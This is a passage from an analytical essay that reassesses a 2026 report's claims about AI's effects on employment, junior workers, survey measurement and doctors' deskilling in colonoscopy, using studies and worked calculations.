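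The idea becomes testable if its supporters commit in advance to a prediction and a date. Firms that spent the most on reorganising should show the deepest dip in productivity and then the strongest recovery. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues gave a rough date for the recovery. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% within three years, so by early 2029. If productivity has not risen by then, asking for three more years will be less persuasive.

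Those executives' accounts of the past fit the J-curve only loosely. The theory predicts a dip in productivity, but most reported no change, though managers might not notice a small dip. And while 69% of the firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Their staff may use it more, but light use would explain flat productivity at least as well as heavy investment does, and with fewer assumptions.

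### What the statistical agencies changed

The most frequent official measure of AI use in American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". The new question is better because a publisher that uses AI only for marketing can now say yes. But measured use rose almost immediately from about 10% to about 18%, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls a widely seen chart from September 2025 in which AI use at large companies appeared to be falling. Nobody can check whether that apparent decline continued, because the Bureau no longer asks the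 same question.

*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that use under the new wording climbed steadily from 17.3% of all businesses in early November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026. Because of a presidential order about terminology, it now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", and it has also changed the examples in the question. Willison hopes the reminder in brackets will prevent confusion, and it may. But if the figures shift this winter, economists will have to work out whether businesses' use of AI changed or the new question only led them to answer differently.

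The Bureau of Labor Statistics has focused on forecasts and on occupations' exposure to AI. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) explains, occupation by occupation, how the bureau allows for AI in its ten-year projections. In August 2026 the bureau published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which sorts occupations into four levels from low to very high. The technology news site TechInformed reports that the ranking combines five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do in each occupation, and two record what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. An official list should at least stop every research team from using a different one. The categories rank occupations against each other and don't measure whether anyone has lost work.

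Most survey questions that would connect AI use to jobs have only been proposed. Congress attached an instruction to the 2026 federal budget telling the Bureau to track AI's effects, including job losses, and nine senators followed up with a letter in the spring. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes adding three short monthly questions to the household survey, so that the same people would report both their AI use and their employment. It also recommends that states add occupations to the wage records that nearly all employers already file. This would give researchers far larger samples than any survey, which would help most with small groups such as young writers. A Senate bill on measuring AI's effects on the workforce was introduced on 10 June 2026 and went to committee. Beech found in August that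 the Labor Department had not yet set up its planned AI research hub.

Meanwhile, the quality of some existing statistics has declined. The share of households that answer the Current Population Survey has fallen over the past decade, and the survey has no data for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the interviews. This gap falls just before the 2026 Report's cut-off.

### What official figures now show

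Beech judged in August 2026 that federal data could not yet show conclusively whether AI was changing the American labour market. The national totals have given no reason to revise that judgement, but there are two newer pieces of evidence from the Census Bureau that were not available when the 2026 Report was written.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3% answered "increased", 2.0% "decreased" and 95.7% "no change", almost the same as two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Information was the only sector where fewer than 92% reported no change. These results are reassuring, but they are percentages of businesses, so a company that cuts a thousand jobs counts as much as a shop that adds one. A manager who never advertised a junior post may well answer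 "no change".

The other, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), points towards harm. This Census Bureau working paper from September compares new graduates by how exposed their college subject is to AI. For the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. The 2026 Report had payroll evidence of fewer jobs for young people in exposed occupations, but no comparable evidence on their pay. In the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employers had adjusted mainly through the number of jobs rather than through wages. Both results can be right, because pay may hold steady for young people who get the exposed jobs while those who miss out earn less elsewhere. Those who miss out would still count as employed, which is one way a real loss could leave national employment unchanged.

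It is a single working paper, and it measures exposure to AI rather than use. Computer science, for example, is an exposed subject, and technology companies had been cutting back on graduate recruitment for reasons that had little to do with AI.

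## Separating the effect of AI from other causes

Technology companies recruited fewer graduates after 2022, and AI is only one possible reason. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many firms were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. A change in American tax law had made software developers more expensive to employ, and junior office work could move to cheaper countries. To measure AI's effect, an economist has to estimate how many graduates these firms would have recruited under the same conditions but without AI. Employment is the natural place to test whether anyone can do this for a diffuse harm, because it has the best data.

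### What an exposure score measures

Most studies of AI and jobs rely on exposure scores, since few countries record who uses AI at work. The best-known scores come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who started from O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation. For each task, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time an average worker needs, with no loss of quality. In the usual version of the score, a task counts in full if the model could do this alone and half if it would need extra software:

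exposure = (tasks halved by the model alone + ½ × tasks halved with extra software) ÷ all tasks

Suppose a junior writer's job has ten tasks. A model alone could halve the time for five of them, such as drafting leaflets. Two more would need software connected to the client's files to save as much time, so they count half each. The other three, such as interviewing people, would take just as long as before. The job's exposure score is (5 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.6. Economists then rank occupations by score and typically compare the top fifth with the rest.

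*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) also uses a newer score from the AI company Anthropic, which counts a task only if people use Anthropic's model Claude for it often enough. Meng and Chen note that this score is not an independent check, because it starts from the same judgements about which tasks AI could speed up.

A high exposure score doesn't show whether jobs will disappear. If AI halves the time it takes to write a leaflet and customers order 50% more leaflets, the publisher needs a quarter fewer writers (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). If leaflets become so cheap that orders triple, it needs 50% more writers (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). The exposure score is the same in both cases. The effect on pay and the number of jobs also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which automating the expert parts of a job opens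 it to more people and lowers the pay, while automating the beginner-level parts raises the pay and reduces the number of jobs.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to AI. Exposed jobs can include both a lawyer who would handle more cases and a typist who would have no work left. The estimate is not based on any assumption about when employers will adopt AI, how many will, or what it will cost. The difference between the two figures largely reflects the larger share of office work in rich countries. If a million people in a poor country moved from farm work to office work, the country's exposure would rise even if nobody had lost a job to AI.

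The 2026 Report's labour section says in its main text that "one study estimates" these jobs are "highly" exposed. The summary at the start of the section omits both qualifications and states the percentages as fact.

An occupation's exposure to AI is also a poor guide to how many of its workers use it. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. Among marketing professionals, 65% had used ChatGPT for work, compared with only 12% of financial advisers. Even among workers who believed ChatGPT could halve the time for a task, only about 23% intended to use it in the following two weeks.

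### Difference-in-differences

To estimate the counterfactual, economists look for a group that AI should barely affect and assume that the exposed group would have followed the same path. The method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from another:

effect of AI = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that affects both equally, such as a general slump, and any lasting difference between them, such as higher pay in one group. This relies on the parallel trends assumption, that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Nobody can check this directly, so economists usually check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

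Suppose no publisher in some country has bought any AI. Interest rates rise, companies cut their advertising budgets, and publishers hire fewer writers, while hospitals are barely affected.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior writers (exposed to AI) | 1,000 | 880 | −120 |
| Junior nurses (hardly exposed) | 1,000 | 980 | −20 |

The estimated effect is −120 − (−20) = −100. This wrongly attributes the loss of 100 writing jobs to AI in a country where no publisher uses it, because the rise in interest rates is a confounder. Checking earlier years wouldn't reveal the mistake if the numbers of writers and nurses had followed the same trend until rates rose. Trainees who build stands for trade fairs would be a better comparison group, since they depend on the same advertising budgets and AI can't do carpentry. If their number also fell from 1,000 to 880, the estimate would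 correctly be zero.

Such a clear comparison is rarely available, so researchers often use older workers as a further control. A slump in publishing, for example, should affect 45-year-old writers as well as 23-year-old ones. Researchers therefore calculate a "triple difference" by taking the gap that has opened between exposed and other young workers and subtracting the same gap for older workers.

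Comparing employment across age groups can still mislead if employers respond to a slump by not hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which employers hire nobody for a year but dismiss nobody either. A year later there are no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter. The older groups are as large as before because younger colleagues have aged into them. Employment has therefore fallen only in the youngest group, although employers froze hiring at every age.

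### Studies that found no overall effect

The 2026 Report bases its statement about overall employment mainly on one Danish and one American study. The Danish economists, Humlum and Vestergaard, have some of the best data on AI adoption. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in the same 11 occupations as in their earlier work, and linked the answers to monthly official records of pay and hours.

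Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who had neither used nor been urged to use them, but these workers had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers compared changes in earnings since November 2022, the difference vanished, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Total hours also changed by the same amount, to within 2%, at workplaces that encouraged chatbots as at other workplaces.

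The main weakness of comparing adopters with non-adopters is that it can't detect an effect that hits both, a problem Humlum and Vestergaard call the "missing intercept". If one publisher stops hiring because it has bought AI, and its rival stops because it expects to buy AI next year, the comparison shows no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such effects have been small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and partly because 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. The second argument is weak for junior hiring, since a survey of people in work misses those who would have applied for jobs that employers never advertised. The records also end in December 2024.

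Bengio and colleagues seem to have cited the wrong paper for this result. Their reference list gives the earlier survey of who uses ChatGPT, which relies on employment records from 2022 and so could not show ChatGPT's later effect on employment. The result was in a companion paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which Humlum and Vestergaard have since revised and renamed. Bengio and colleagues also call the research "national-level", although its main comparisons are among workers and among workplaces within 11 occupations.

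Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab studied the whole American labour market. They used the official household survey to examine whether the mix of occupations had changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release, compared with the years after earlier technologies such as the internet. They found no clear break. Because the study has no comparison group unaffected by AI, it cannot show whether AI caused a change.

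The Report's list of updates adds a third null result. Bharat Chandar compared occupations more and less exposed to AI in the household survey and found no systematic difference in employment. He and two other economists also wrote the payroll study, which found a different result for young workers.

### Studies that found fewer junior workers

That payroll study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with those in less exposed ones. In the version the 2026 Report cites, employment in the most exposed group had fallen by 13% relative to the less exposed group. The estimate accounts for shocks to whole firms by comparing occupations within the same firm in the same month. For example, if a struggling publisher cuts every department by a tenth, the comparison between its junior writers and junior warehouse staff does not change.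 But a cause that affects only the writers, such as moving their work abroad, would still look like an effect of AI. The study's other main weakness is that it measures exposure to AI but not whether a given employer uses it.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, tries to fill that gap with American résumés and job advertisements. It reports that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors rather than because more juniors left. It counts a firm as an adopter if its advertisements ask for skills in generative AI. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this proxy captures the use of chatbots, which requires no specialist. A firm that advertises for AI specialists may also be reorganising for other reasons, which could itself reduce junior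 hiring.

Bouke Klein Teeselink compared British firms by how exposed their staff were to AI. The more exposed firms slowed their hiring after ChatGPT's release, especially for junior posts. This evidence is useful because Britain has different taxes and a different central bank, but the study still measures exposure to AI rather than use of it. Highly exposed firms are also likely to be concentrated in finance, technology and professional services, where hiring may have slowed even without AI.

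The Danish data allow a more direct test of adoption. Young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell there too, by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 8%. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The largest effect compatible with the estimates is about a third of a percentage point at those workplaces, which made up 43% of the total:

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

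AI adoption could explain at most about a quarter of the Danish decline, and the best estimate is that it explains none. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the cause may be the wider economy or hiring freezes by employers who expect AI to change their needs. In the second case, AI would have reduced junior hiring even at employers that had not adopted it.

### Freelance platforms

Clients can stop ordering from a freelancer within days, so an effect of AI should appear on online platforms sooner than in payrolls. Xiang Hui and colleagues compared freelance writers with freelancers whose work ChatGPT affected less, and the 2026 Report cites their finding that writers' jobs and earnings fell. The falls appeared within four months of ChatGPT's release, which supports attributing them to AI, since few other causes would affect writers in particular in that time.

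Ole Teutloff and colleagues sorted the skills in freelance job postings by whether ChatGPT could replace them, complement them or do neither. The Report draws on their study to contrast writing and translation, where demand fell, with machine learning programming, where it rose. The rise is hard to attribute to ChatGPT's effect on existing work, because the AI boom would have created demand for people who build AI anyway.

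Neither study can show where the lost work went. A client who stops commissioning blog posts may be using ChatGPT, or may have given the job to an employee or moved to another platform. Small one-off orders are also the easiest writing work to hand to a chatbot, so a fall in work on a freelance platform may exaggerate what will happen to salaried writers.

### How all the results can be true

A fall among the young is compatible with a flat total if the young are a small enough part of it. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data to the first half of 2026, estimates both for the same occupations. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of the change in exposure, a statistical unit of difference between occupations. Workers under 30 hold about a quarter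 of these jobs:

¼ × −8% = −2%

The estimate for workers of all ages was −1.9%, with a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points. On its own, this estimate shows no statistically significant effect, but it is almost exactly what the losses among young workers imply.

Timing explains some of the disagreement between the household survey and the payroll records. Meng and Chen found almost no relative decline for young exposed workers in the survey between November 2022 and June 2025, but their method could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 11%. A gap that grew steadily to 13% by the end of that period would have averaged only 6 or 7%. Chandar could therefore have found nothing in the survey even if the decline he and his colleagues found in payrolls was real.

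The results on adoption are harder to reconcile. American firms that advertised for AI skills cut junior hiring relative to senior hiring, but Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not. Both findings could be correct if the American firms adopted AI much more extensively, perhaps by building it into their products or procedures, while the Danish employers only told staff to try a chatbot. Alternatively, one of the two measures of adoption may be misleading.

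### The case for interest rates

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, the US Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in forty years. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue that the rate rises explain most of the payroll result. Google sells AI, so they have an interest in the answer, but anyone with the same job-advertisement data can check their main points.

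Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell steeply for the rest of the year. Almost half of the total decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet think it implausible that companies could have redesigned their work around ChatGPT within about six months, before the business version came out in August 2023. They also found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, consistent with their hiring-freeze example.

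Exposed jobs are also concentrated in certain industries. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet regard these industries as especially sensitive to borrowing costs and uncertainty. Vacancies in exposed occupations also fell more than other vacancies in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the cause.

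*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports similar timing in unemployment insurance records. The risk of unemployment in the most exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. This is evidence against attributing the whole downturn to ChatGPT, but it is weaker evidence about beginners, because many of them can't claim unemployment insurance.

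In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. They split occupations into two halves by rate sensitivity, and young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse than average in both. They admit that their measure of sensitivity is coarse and doesn't distinguish young workers from old.

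Both sides rely on a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens and colleagues on which workers suffer when interest rates rise. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that people in easily automated jobs suffer more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its figures for each occupation and found the opposite pattern for jobs exposed to language models. Both can be right, probably because the routine work that older machines could automate differs from the writing and programming that a language model can do.

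The critics were partly right about timing. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline became noticeable only in 2024. They now say the earlier falls probably had other causes, at least in part. The later start also answers the objection that firms could not have reorganised so fast, since they had more than a year to do so by 2024.

The hiring-freeze argument weakens over time. The 22-year-olds whom employers did not hire in 2022 turned 26 in 2026 and left the group aged 22 to 25, so a freeze that ended in 2023 can't explain a gap that was still growing in June 2026. Interest rates could explain the gap only if employers kept hiring fewer beginners in exposed jobs than in other jobs long after rates peaked in 2023.

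### Over-hiring, tax and offshoring

Some firms hired too many people in 2021 and early 2022, when demand for online services was high and borrowing was cheap. If they over-hired young programmers in particular, the later fall in those workers' employment would only be a return to normal. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, report that the relative position of young workers in AI-exposed jobs was already back to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the decline since then has taken it below that level. The decline also persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, where over-hiring was most notorious.

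Meng and Chen's survey data give weaker support. The relative decline by 2025–26 is still about 11% when measured against 2019 instead of 2022, but the margin of error includes zero. Over-hiring probably explains some of the fall among software developers and little of the rest.

The tax explanation also applies mainly to software. Until 2022, an American company could deduct the whole cost of research, including most software development, from its taxable income in the year it spent the money. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction for research done in the United States over five years and could claim only a tenth in the first. A company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers made no profit, but under the new rule it had $900,000 of taxable income and owed $189,000 in tax at the 21% rate. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

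Brynjolfsson and colleagues list no test that deals with this rule directly, but the indirect evidence suggests that it explains at most a small part of the gap. The gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, customer service work is not research, and the rule doesn't apply to employers in Denmark or Britain. If the rule were the main cause, junior hiring should also have begun to recover after the tax cut of July 2025, but the gap grew. Firms may respond slowly to a tax cut, but for the rule to be the main cause, they would have to be much slower to hire after this one than they were to stop hiring after the original change.

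Offshoring is harder to rule out. Work that a person can do entirely on a screen, from a written brief, is easy to give to a language model and easy to send abroad, so the same occupations are exposed to both. In their most relevant test, Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for whether a job can be done remotely, and the gap remains. But a job that can be done from home isn't necessarily suited to a supplier abroad, so this control is only a proxy for whether the job can be offshored. The Danish and British findings don't rule out offshoring either, because employers in those countries can also offshore work.

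Two facts are weak evidence against offshoring as the main cause. Older workers in the same occupations have kept their jobs, although a firm could move work abroad by leaving only junior posts unfilled. The tax change also discouraged American firms from doing research overseas, since they had to spread the deduction for foreign research over 15 years. A proper test would compare each firm's junior staff at home with its staff and contractors abroad, which isn't possible with payroll records from one country.

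Education may matter more than any of these. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap shrinks when they compare young workers with similar education. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, so weak demand for graduates would look like an effect of AI even if it had another cause. But if AI reduced demand for all graduates, comparing them only with each other would hide part of its effect.

### The evidence in late 2026

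When Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised their study in August 2026, they put employment of young workers in exposed occupations 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. By the same measure, the gap had been 15% in July 2025. The 19% is easy to misread as the share of jobs lost. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others:

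0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% below

About half of the gap therefore comes from growth elsewhere. Some of this growth may come from young people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. If so, the comparison counts them twice, for example as a loss in writing jobs and a gain in nursing jobs. The 19% would then overstate the effect of AI even if AI were the only cause.

The revision strengthens the study in some ways and weakens it in others. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist their work. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce that pattern. But some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's total hiring still point the same way,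 but they now depend more on the choice of method. The 13% figure in the version the 2026 Report cites came from such an estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as "early, descriptive indicators", not estimates of what AI caused.

In November 2026, Meng and Chen compared the decline with the aftermath of earlier recessions. They used official records of employment by industry to calculate how far young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind relative to older workers. The gap was about 16% by the end of 2025, compared with about 15% after the 2001 recession and about 18% after the 2008–09 recession. Language models played no part in the two earlier gaps, so a gap of this size among young workers is not in itself a sign of AI's effect.

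The comparison doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because the United States had no recession between 2023 and 2025. In ordinary periods between 2004 and 2019, the same measure mostly stayed between −8% and +9%, so the recent fall is unusual for a growing economy. In the earlier recessions, employment in exposed industries also fell among older workers. This time, their employment in those industries seems to have risen slightly, though the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

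Meng and Chen also shuffled the exposure labels among industries at random to see how often chance would produce so large a gap. Shuffling across the whole economy almost never did, but when they shuffled only within broad sectors, about one shuffle in eight produced a gap at least as large. The gap may therefore come from something that affects whole sectors, such as finance or information, rather than from how exposed particular industries within them are. Their test of interest rates was too weak to show whether rates caused the gap.

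In the household survey, the number of young people in exposed occupations fell by about 12% relative to other occupations, but only from July 2025 onwards. The number in exposed occupations hardly changed, while the number in other occupations grew by about 8%. When Meng and Chen give small groups of workers as much weight as large ones, the estimated decline shrinks to 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* reports that the unemployment rate of young workers in exposed occupations has not risen, which fits a shortage of openings better than widespread dismissals.

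Several independent American sources show that beginners have fallen behind in jobs exposed to AI, and the gap has lasted too long for the interest rate rises of 2022 to fully explain it. AI is now a more likely partial cause than it was when the 2026 Report came out. Nobody has measured its share, and the best study of actual adoption, from Denmark, found an effect close to zero up to the end of 2024. However, the study's comparison could not have detected hiring freezes by employers who expected AI but had not yet adopted it, and the American gap grew most after 2024.

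### Whether the 2026 Report's wording still holds

Nothing published since February contradicts the statement that research finds "no discernible relationship" between AI and overall employment. The August revision of the payroll study also found no economy-wide displacement.

The Report says that young workers' employment in exposed jobs has declined, while that of older workers has held steady or risen. This has also held up fairly well. Payroll and industry records both show a fall for young workers. The household survey shows only that their employment in exposed jobs hasn't grown as it has in other jobs, so "declined relative to other young workers" would be safer.

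It is harder to defend the report's introductory sentence, which says some studies suggest that "AI adoption is disproportionately affecting junior workers". Of the three studies it cites, the payroll study and the British one measure exposure to AI, and only the résumé study tries to measure adoption, through job advertisements. Humlum and Vestergaard had already asked employees directly whether their workplaces encouraged chatbots, and found no difference for juniors between workplaces that did and those that did not. Bengio and colleagues cite this Danish research on overall employment but don't mention the result for juniors. Both in February 2026 and now, the evidence supports the weaker claim that junior employment has fallen behind in occupations where AI could do much of the work, and that AI may be one of the reasons.

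## Surveys, self-assessments and short experiments

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about chatbots and checked the workers' pay in official records. Most researchers who study AI use have no such records and rely on self-reports or on experiments lasting from a few minutes to a few weeks. The 2026 Report takes its figures on American adoption, and much of its evidence on human autonomy, from studies like these.

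### Who answers and what they are asked

A survey shows how a group of people answered a question at one time. If researchers picked the group at random and nearly everyone replied, the answers also show roughly what the rest of the population would have said. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points, but that accounts only for chance, not for the more serious errors.

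People who reply to a survey may differ from people who don't. Suppose a publisher surveys its 1,000 staff about AI, which 200 of them use. Half of the users reply because the subject interests them, but only a quarter of the others do. The publisher gets answers from 100 users and 200 non-users and concludes that a third of its staff use AI, when the true share is a fifth. A larger survey would reduce random error but not this bias. Researchers can correct for age or education because they know how common each group is in the population, but they don't know how interested the people who didn't reply are in AI.

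People also differ in what they count as "using AI". Two editors may both read the automatic summaries above their search results, but one will report using AI and the other won't, because she has never opened a chatbot.

The 2026 Report's two sets of American adoption figures differ mainly because researchers asked different people different questions. Jonathan Hartley and colleagues surveyed individual adults and found a rise from 30% to 46% of workers. A 2024 paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues used the Census Bureau's survey of businesses and found a range from 1.4% to 18% by sector.

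| | Hartley and colleagues | Bonney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Individuals | One person on behalf of a business |
| What counts as AI | Generative AI | Any AI, including older kinds such as voice recognition |
| What the use is for | Anything at work | Producing goods or services |
| Period | Since the tools became public | The previous two weeks |

The first survey counts someone as a user even if they tried ChatGPT at work once in 2023 and never went back. In the second, a firm can truthfully answer no even if all its staff use chatbots for their emails.

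Counting businesses instead of employees also changes the adoption rate. For example, one firm might have 910 employees and nine others ten each. If only the large firm uses AI, 10% of the businesses have adopted it, but 91% of the employees work for an adopter. Bengio and colleagues don't mention that the sector figures are percentages of businesses. They also cite these figures in a passage on general-purpose AI, although the Census question covered narrow AI too.

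The rise from 30% to 46% is more reliable than either figure alone, because a survey repeated with the same method tends to have similar errors each time, and these partly cancel out in the comparison. The rise shows that many more people had tried generative AI at work, but not how much they used it or what for.

### Whether people can judge their own performance

The Interim Report cites an OECD survey of 5,334 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries, in which about 80% of those who used AI said it had improved their performance. The OECD ran the survey in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so most of the workers must have had narrow AI in mind, such as software that inspects parts or flags suspicious payments.

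The survey would also have missed some of the people with the worst experiences. A worker whose employer had replaced her with software was no longer there to answer, and one who had found the software useless might have stopped using it. The people who did answer may have been wrong about their own work, and we can't tell from a survey unless someone also measures the work.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared programmers' estimates of how AI affected their speed with measured times in a trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

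The slowdown is no guide to programming today, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than current ones and the sample was only 16 people. The programmers' mistake is more relevant to surveys. They were experts who had just finished the work, but on average they still got the direction of the effect wrong. In a survey like the OECD's, most of them would presumably have said that AI had improved their performance.

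A junior writer, for example, might remember that the chatbot drafted her leaflet in ten seconds but forget the forty minutes she then spent correcting it. The OECD result is good evidence that most workers who used AI were pleased with it, but weak evidence that they worked better. Self-assessments can also understate AI's benefits. The executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity at their firms may have overlooked a real gain.

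### What autonomy means and how to measure it

An economist who distrusts what workers report can at least look up their wages. There is no equivalent record of human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, meaning that people can set goals that reflect their own values and act on them. They divide it into three parts:

- authenticity, which means that a person's values and motives are her own and not the result of manipulation or deception
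- agency, which means that she has the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on her choices
- competence, which means that she can understand, plan and control herself well enough for the other two

This is a reasonable summary of the philosophy, but without an agreed definition, a researcher's choice of what to measure can decide the result. Suppose a junior writer always asks a chatbot for three headlines and picks one. She chooses freely and likes the result, so a questionnaire about agency would show no harm. A test of competence would show harm if she could no longer write a headline herself. If the chatbot had gradually changed her idea of a good headline, that might be a loss of authenticity, but nobody could show it without a record of her earlier taste. She may also have gained autonomy overall if she spends the time she saves on a novel.

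One experiment in the 2026 Report comes fairly close to measuring authenticity. People who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in their text and in their own views. But people also change their minds after reading a newspaper, and a shift after one writing task may not last.

Most of the section's other evidence concerns competence or wellbeing. The four studies below measure things that are at best proxies for autonomy: how often doctors find growths in the bowel, how people rate their own thinking, whether online workers correct mistakes, and why people talk to AI companions.

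### Doctors who work without AI after using it

According to the 2026 Report, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had "dropped by 6%" three months after they began working with it. The figure comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish colonoscopy centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but they used it only on certain days. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software by the same 19 experienced doctors.

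Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4%:

28.4% − 22.4% = 6.0 percentage points

6.0 ÷ 28.4 ≈ 21%

The Report's "6%" is therefore a fall in percentage points. The relative fall was 21%, more than three times what a reader would take the sentence to mean. The word "tumours", however, makes the result sound more serious than it was. Most of the growths the doctors found were adenomas, which are benign but may later become cancerous. The doctors found cancer in six patients before the change and eight afterwards, and the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference, but they show no sign that the doctors missed more cancers or advanced adenomas.

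The software is also narrow AI, since it only marks growths in the bowel. Skills may well fade in the same way whichever kind of AI takes over the task, but the study is not direct evidence about the technology the Report covers.

The doctors may not have lost any skill. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to examine people on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations of the type studied rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the extra work could explain the decline, because tired or hurried doctors find less. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and finds a change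 of habit more plausible.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the decline remained. They could not adjust for how long the doctors spent looking, because they had no data on it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, counts this among the study's main weaknesses, along with other differences between the two groups of patients that the adjustment may have missed.

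With the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas or cancers in 25.3% of examinations, which is better than the 22.4% without it in the same months but no better than the 28.4% before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse. A heavier workload or a healthier set of patients would also have lowered the rates both with and without the software, so the results are consistent with either explanation. The decline was steepest at the centre with the best initial rate, which fell by 12 percentage points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

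The Report had little else to cite. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identifies the Polish study as the only direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

A larger, more recent study suggests the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

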